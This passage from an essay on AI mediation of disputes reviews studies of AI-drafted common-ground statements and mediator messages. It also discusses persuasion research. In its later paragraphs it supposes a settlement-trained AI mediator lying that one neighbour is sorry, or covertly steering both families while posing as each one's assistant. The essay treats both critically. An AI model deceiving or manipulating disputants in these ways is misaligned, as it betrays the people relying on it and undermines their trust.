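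In practice, an assistant should probably offer Tarn something besides calm. It could decline to help him ruin Venner and still help him petition for longer manslaughter sentences. A change in the law would apply to everyone, including any of Tarn's relatives who got into a fight outside a pub, so he has a reason to ask only for what he thinks is fair.

### AI mediators

Researchers have started to test whether AI can help people reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a public policy question. A language model drafted statements that might express common ground, another model predicted how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picked the winner. The members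 then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, roughly equivalent to four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly split question. The revised statements reflected dissenters' criticisms as well as the majority's view. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

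Those are modest gains, and the human mediators were participants assigned to the role, without professional training. The groups discussed topics like childcare and the voting age. Their members had no history of killings between them, and endorsing a statement didn't require them to give anything up. The machine also chose its statements using predicted preferences. This is less worrying for choosing wording than for choosing outcomes, because anyone who disliked a statement could refuse to endorse it.

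Disputes between individuals are closer to the Marrens' case. In *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) gave language models 50 written disputes and asked them to choose a type of intervention and write the mediator's message. In a blind comparison, evaluators judged the models' choice of intervention at least as good as the human one in 62% of cases, and their messages at least as good in 84%. The disputes were scenarios, though, so no actual disputants read or answered the messages, and good mediators do much of their work after somebody has replied badly.

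The most striking test took place during a war, from April to July 2024. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process with about 138 people, including Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank. Language models helped draft joint statements, and the organisers looked for those with support on both sides. At least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with every statement in the final set. This is much better evidence that AI can help people across a violent divide than a discussion of childcare is. But the participants already worked for peace, so the test did not include people like Tarn. Some of the statements were also demands addressed to world leaders, which are easier to agree on than concessions to each other.

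All three studies counted a statement or message as successful if people approved of it. None measured whether anybody later paid compensation, kept a promise or gave up a plan for revenge.

A mediator trained to produce settlements would also have a reason to manipulate people into them. If an apology from Paul would make Ruth settle, the quickest way to get a settlement is to tell her he is sorry, whether he is or not. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The subject was politics, but a mediator trained hard to persuade could well become less accurate too.

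A lie told to make peace might do less harm than another year of complaints to the council. But it could easily be discovered, because the families are next-door neighbours and Ruth may one day thank Paul for an apology he never made. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec rules out using the company's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation and makes no exception for good causes.

Role-based norms are useful here because a mediator's duties differ from an assistant's. Ruth's assistant works for her and can advise her to hold out for more. A mediator owes the same honesty to both families and shouldn't favour either. If one company's AI served as assistant to both neighbours and quietly steered them towards a settlement, each would be relying on an adviser whose real aim was to end the dispute. The company would do better to offer mediation openly, as a separate service that both families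 must agree to use. It could also let Ruth and Paul read every message the mediator passed on in their names, although some settlements depend on neither side knowing exactly what the other said.
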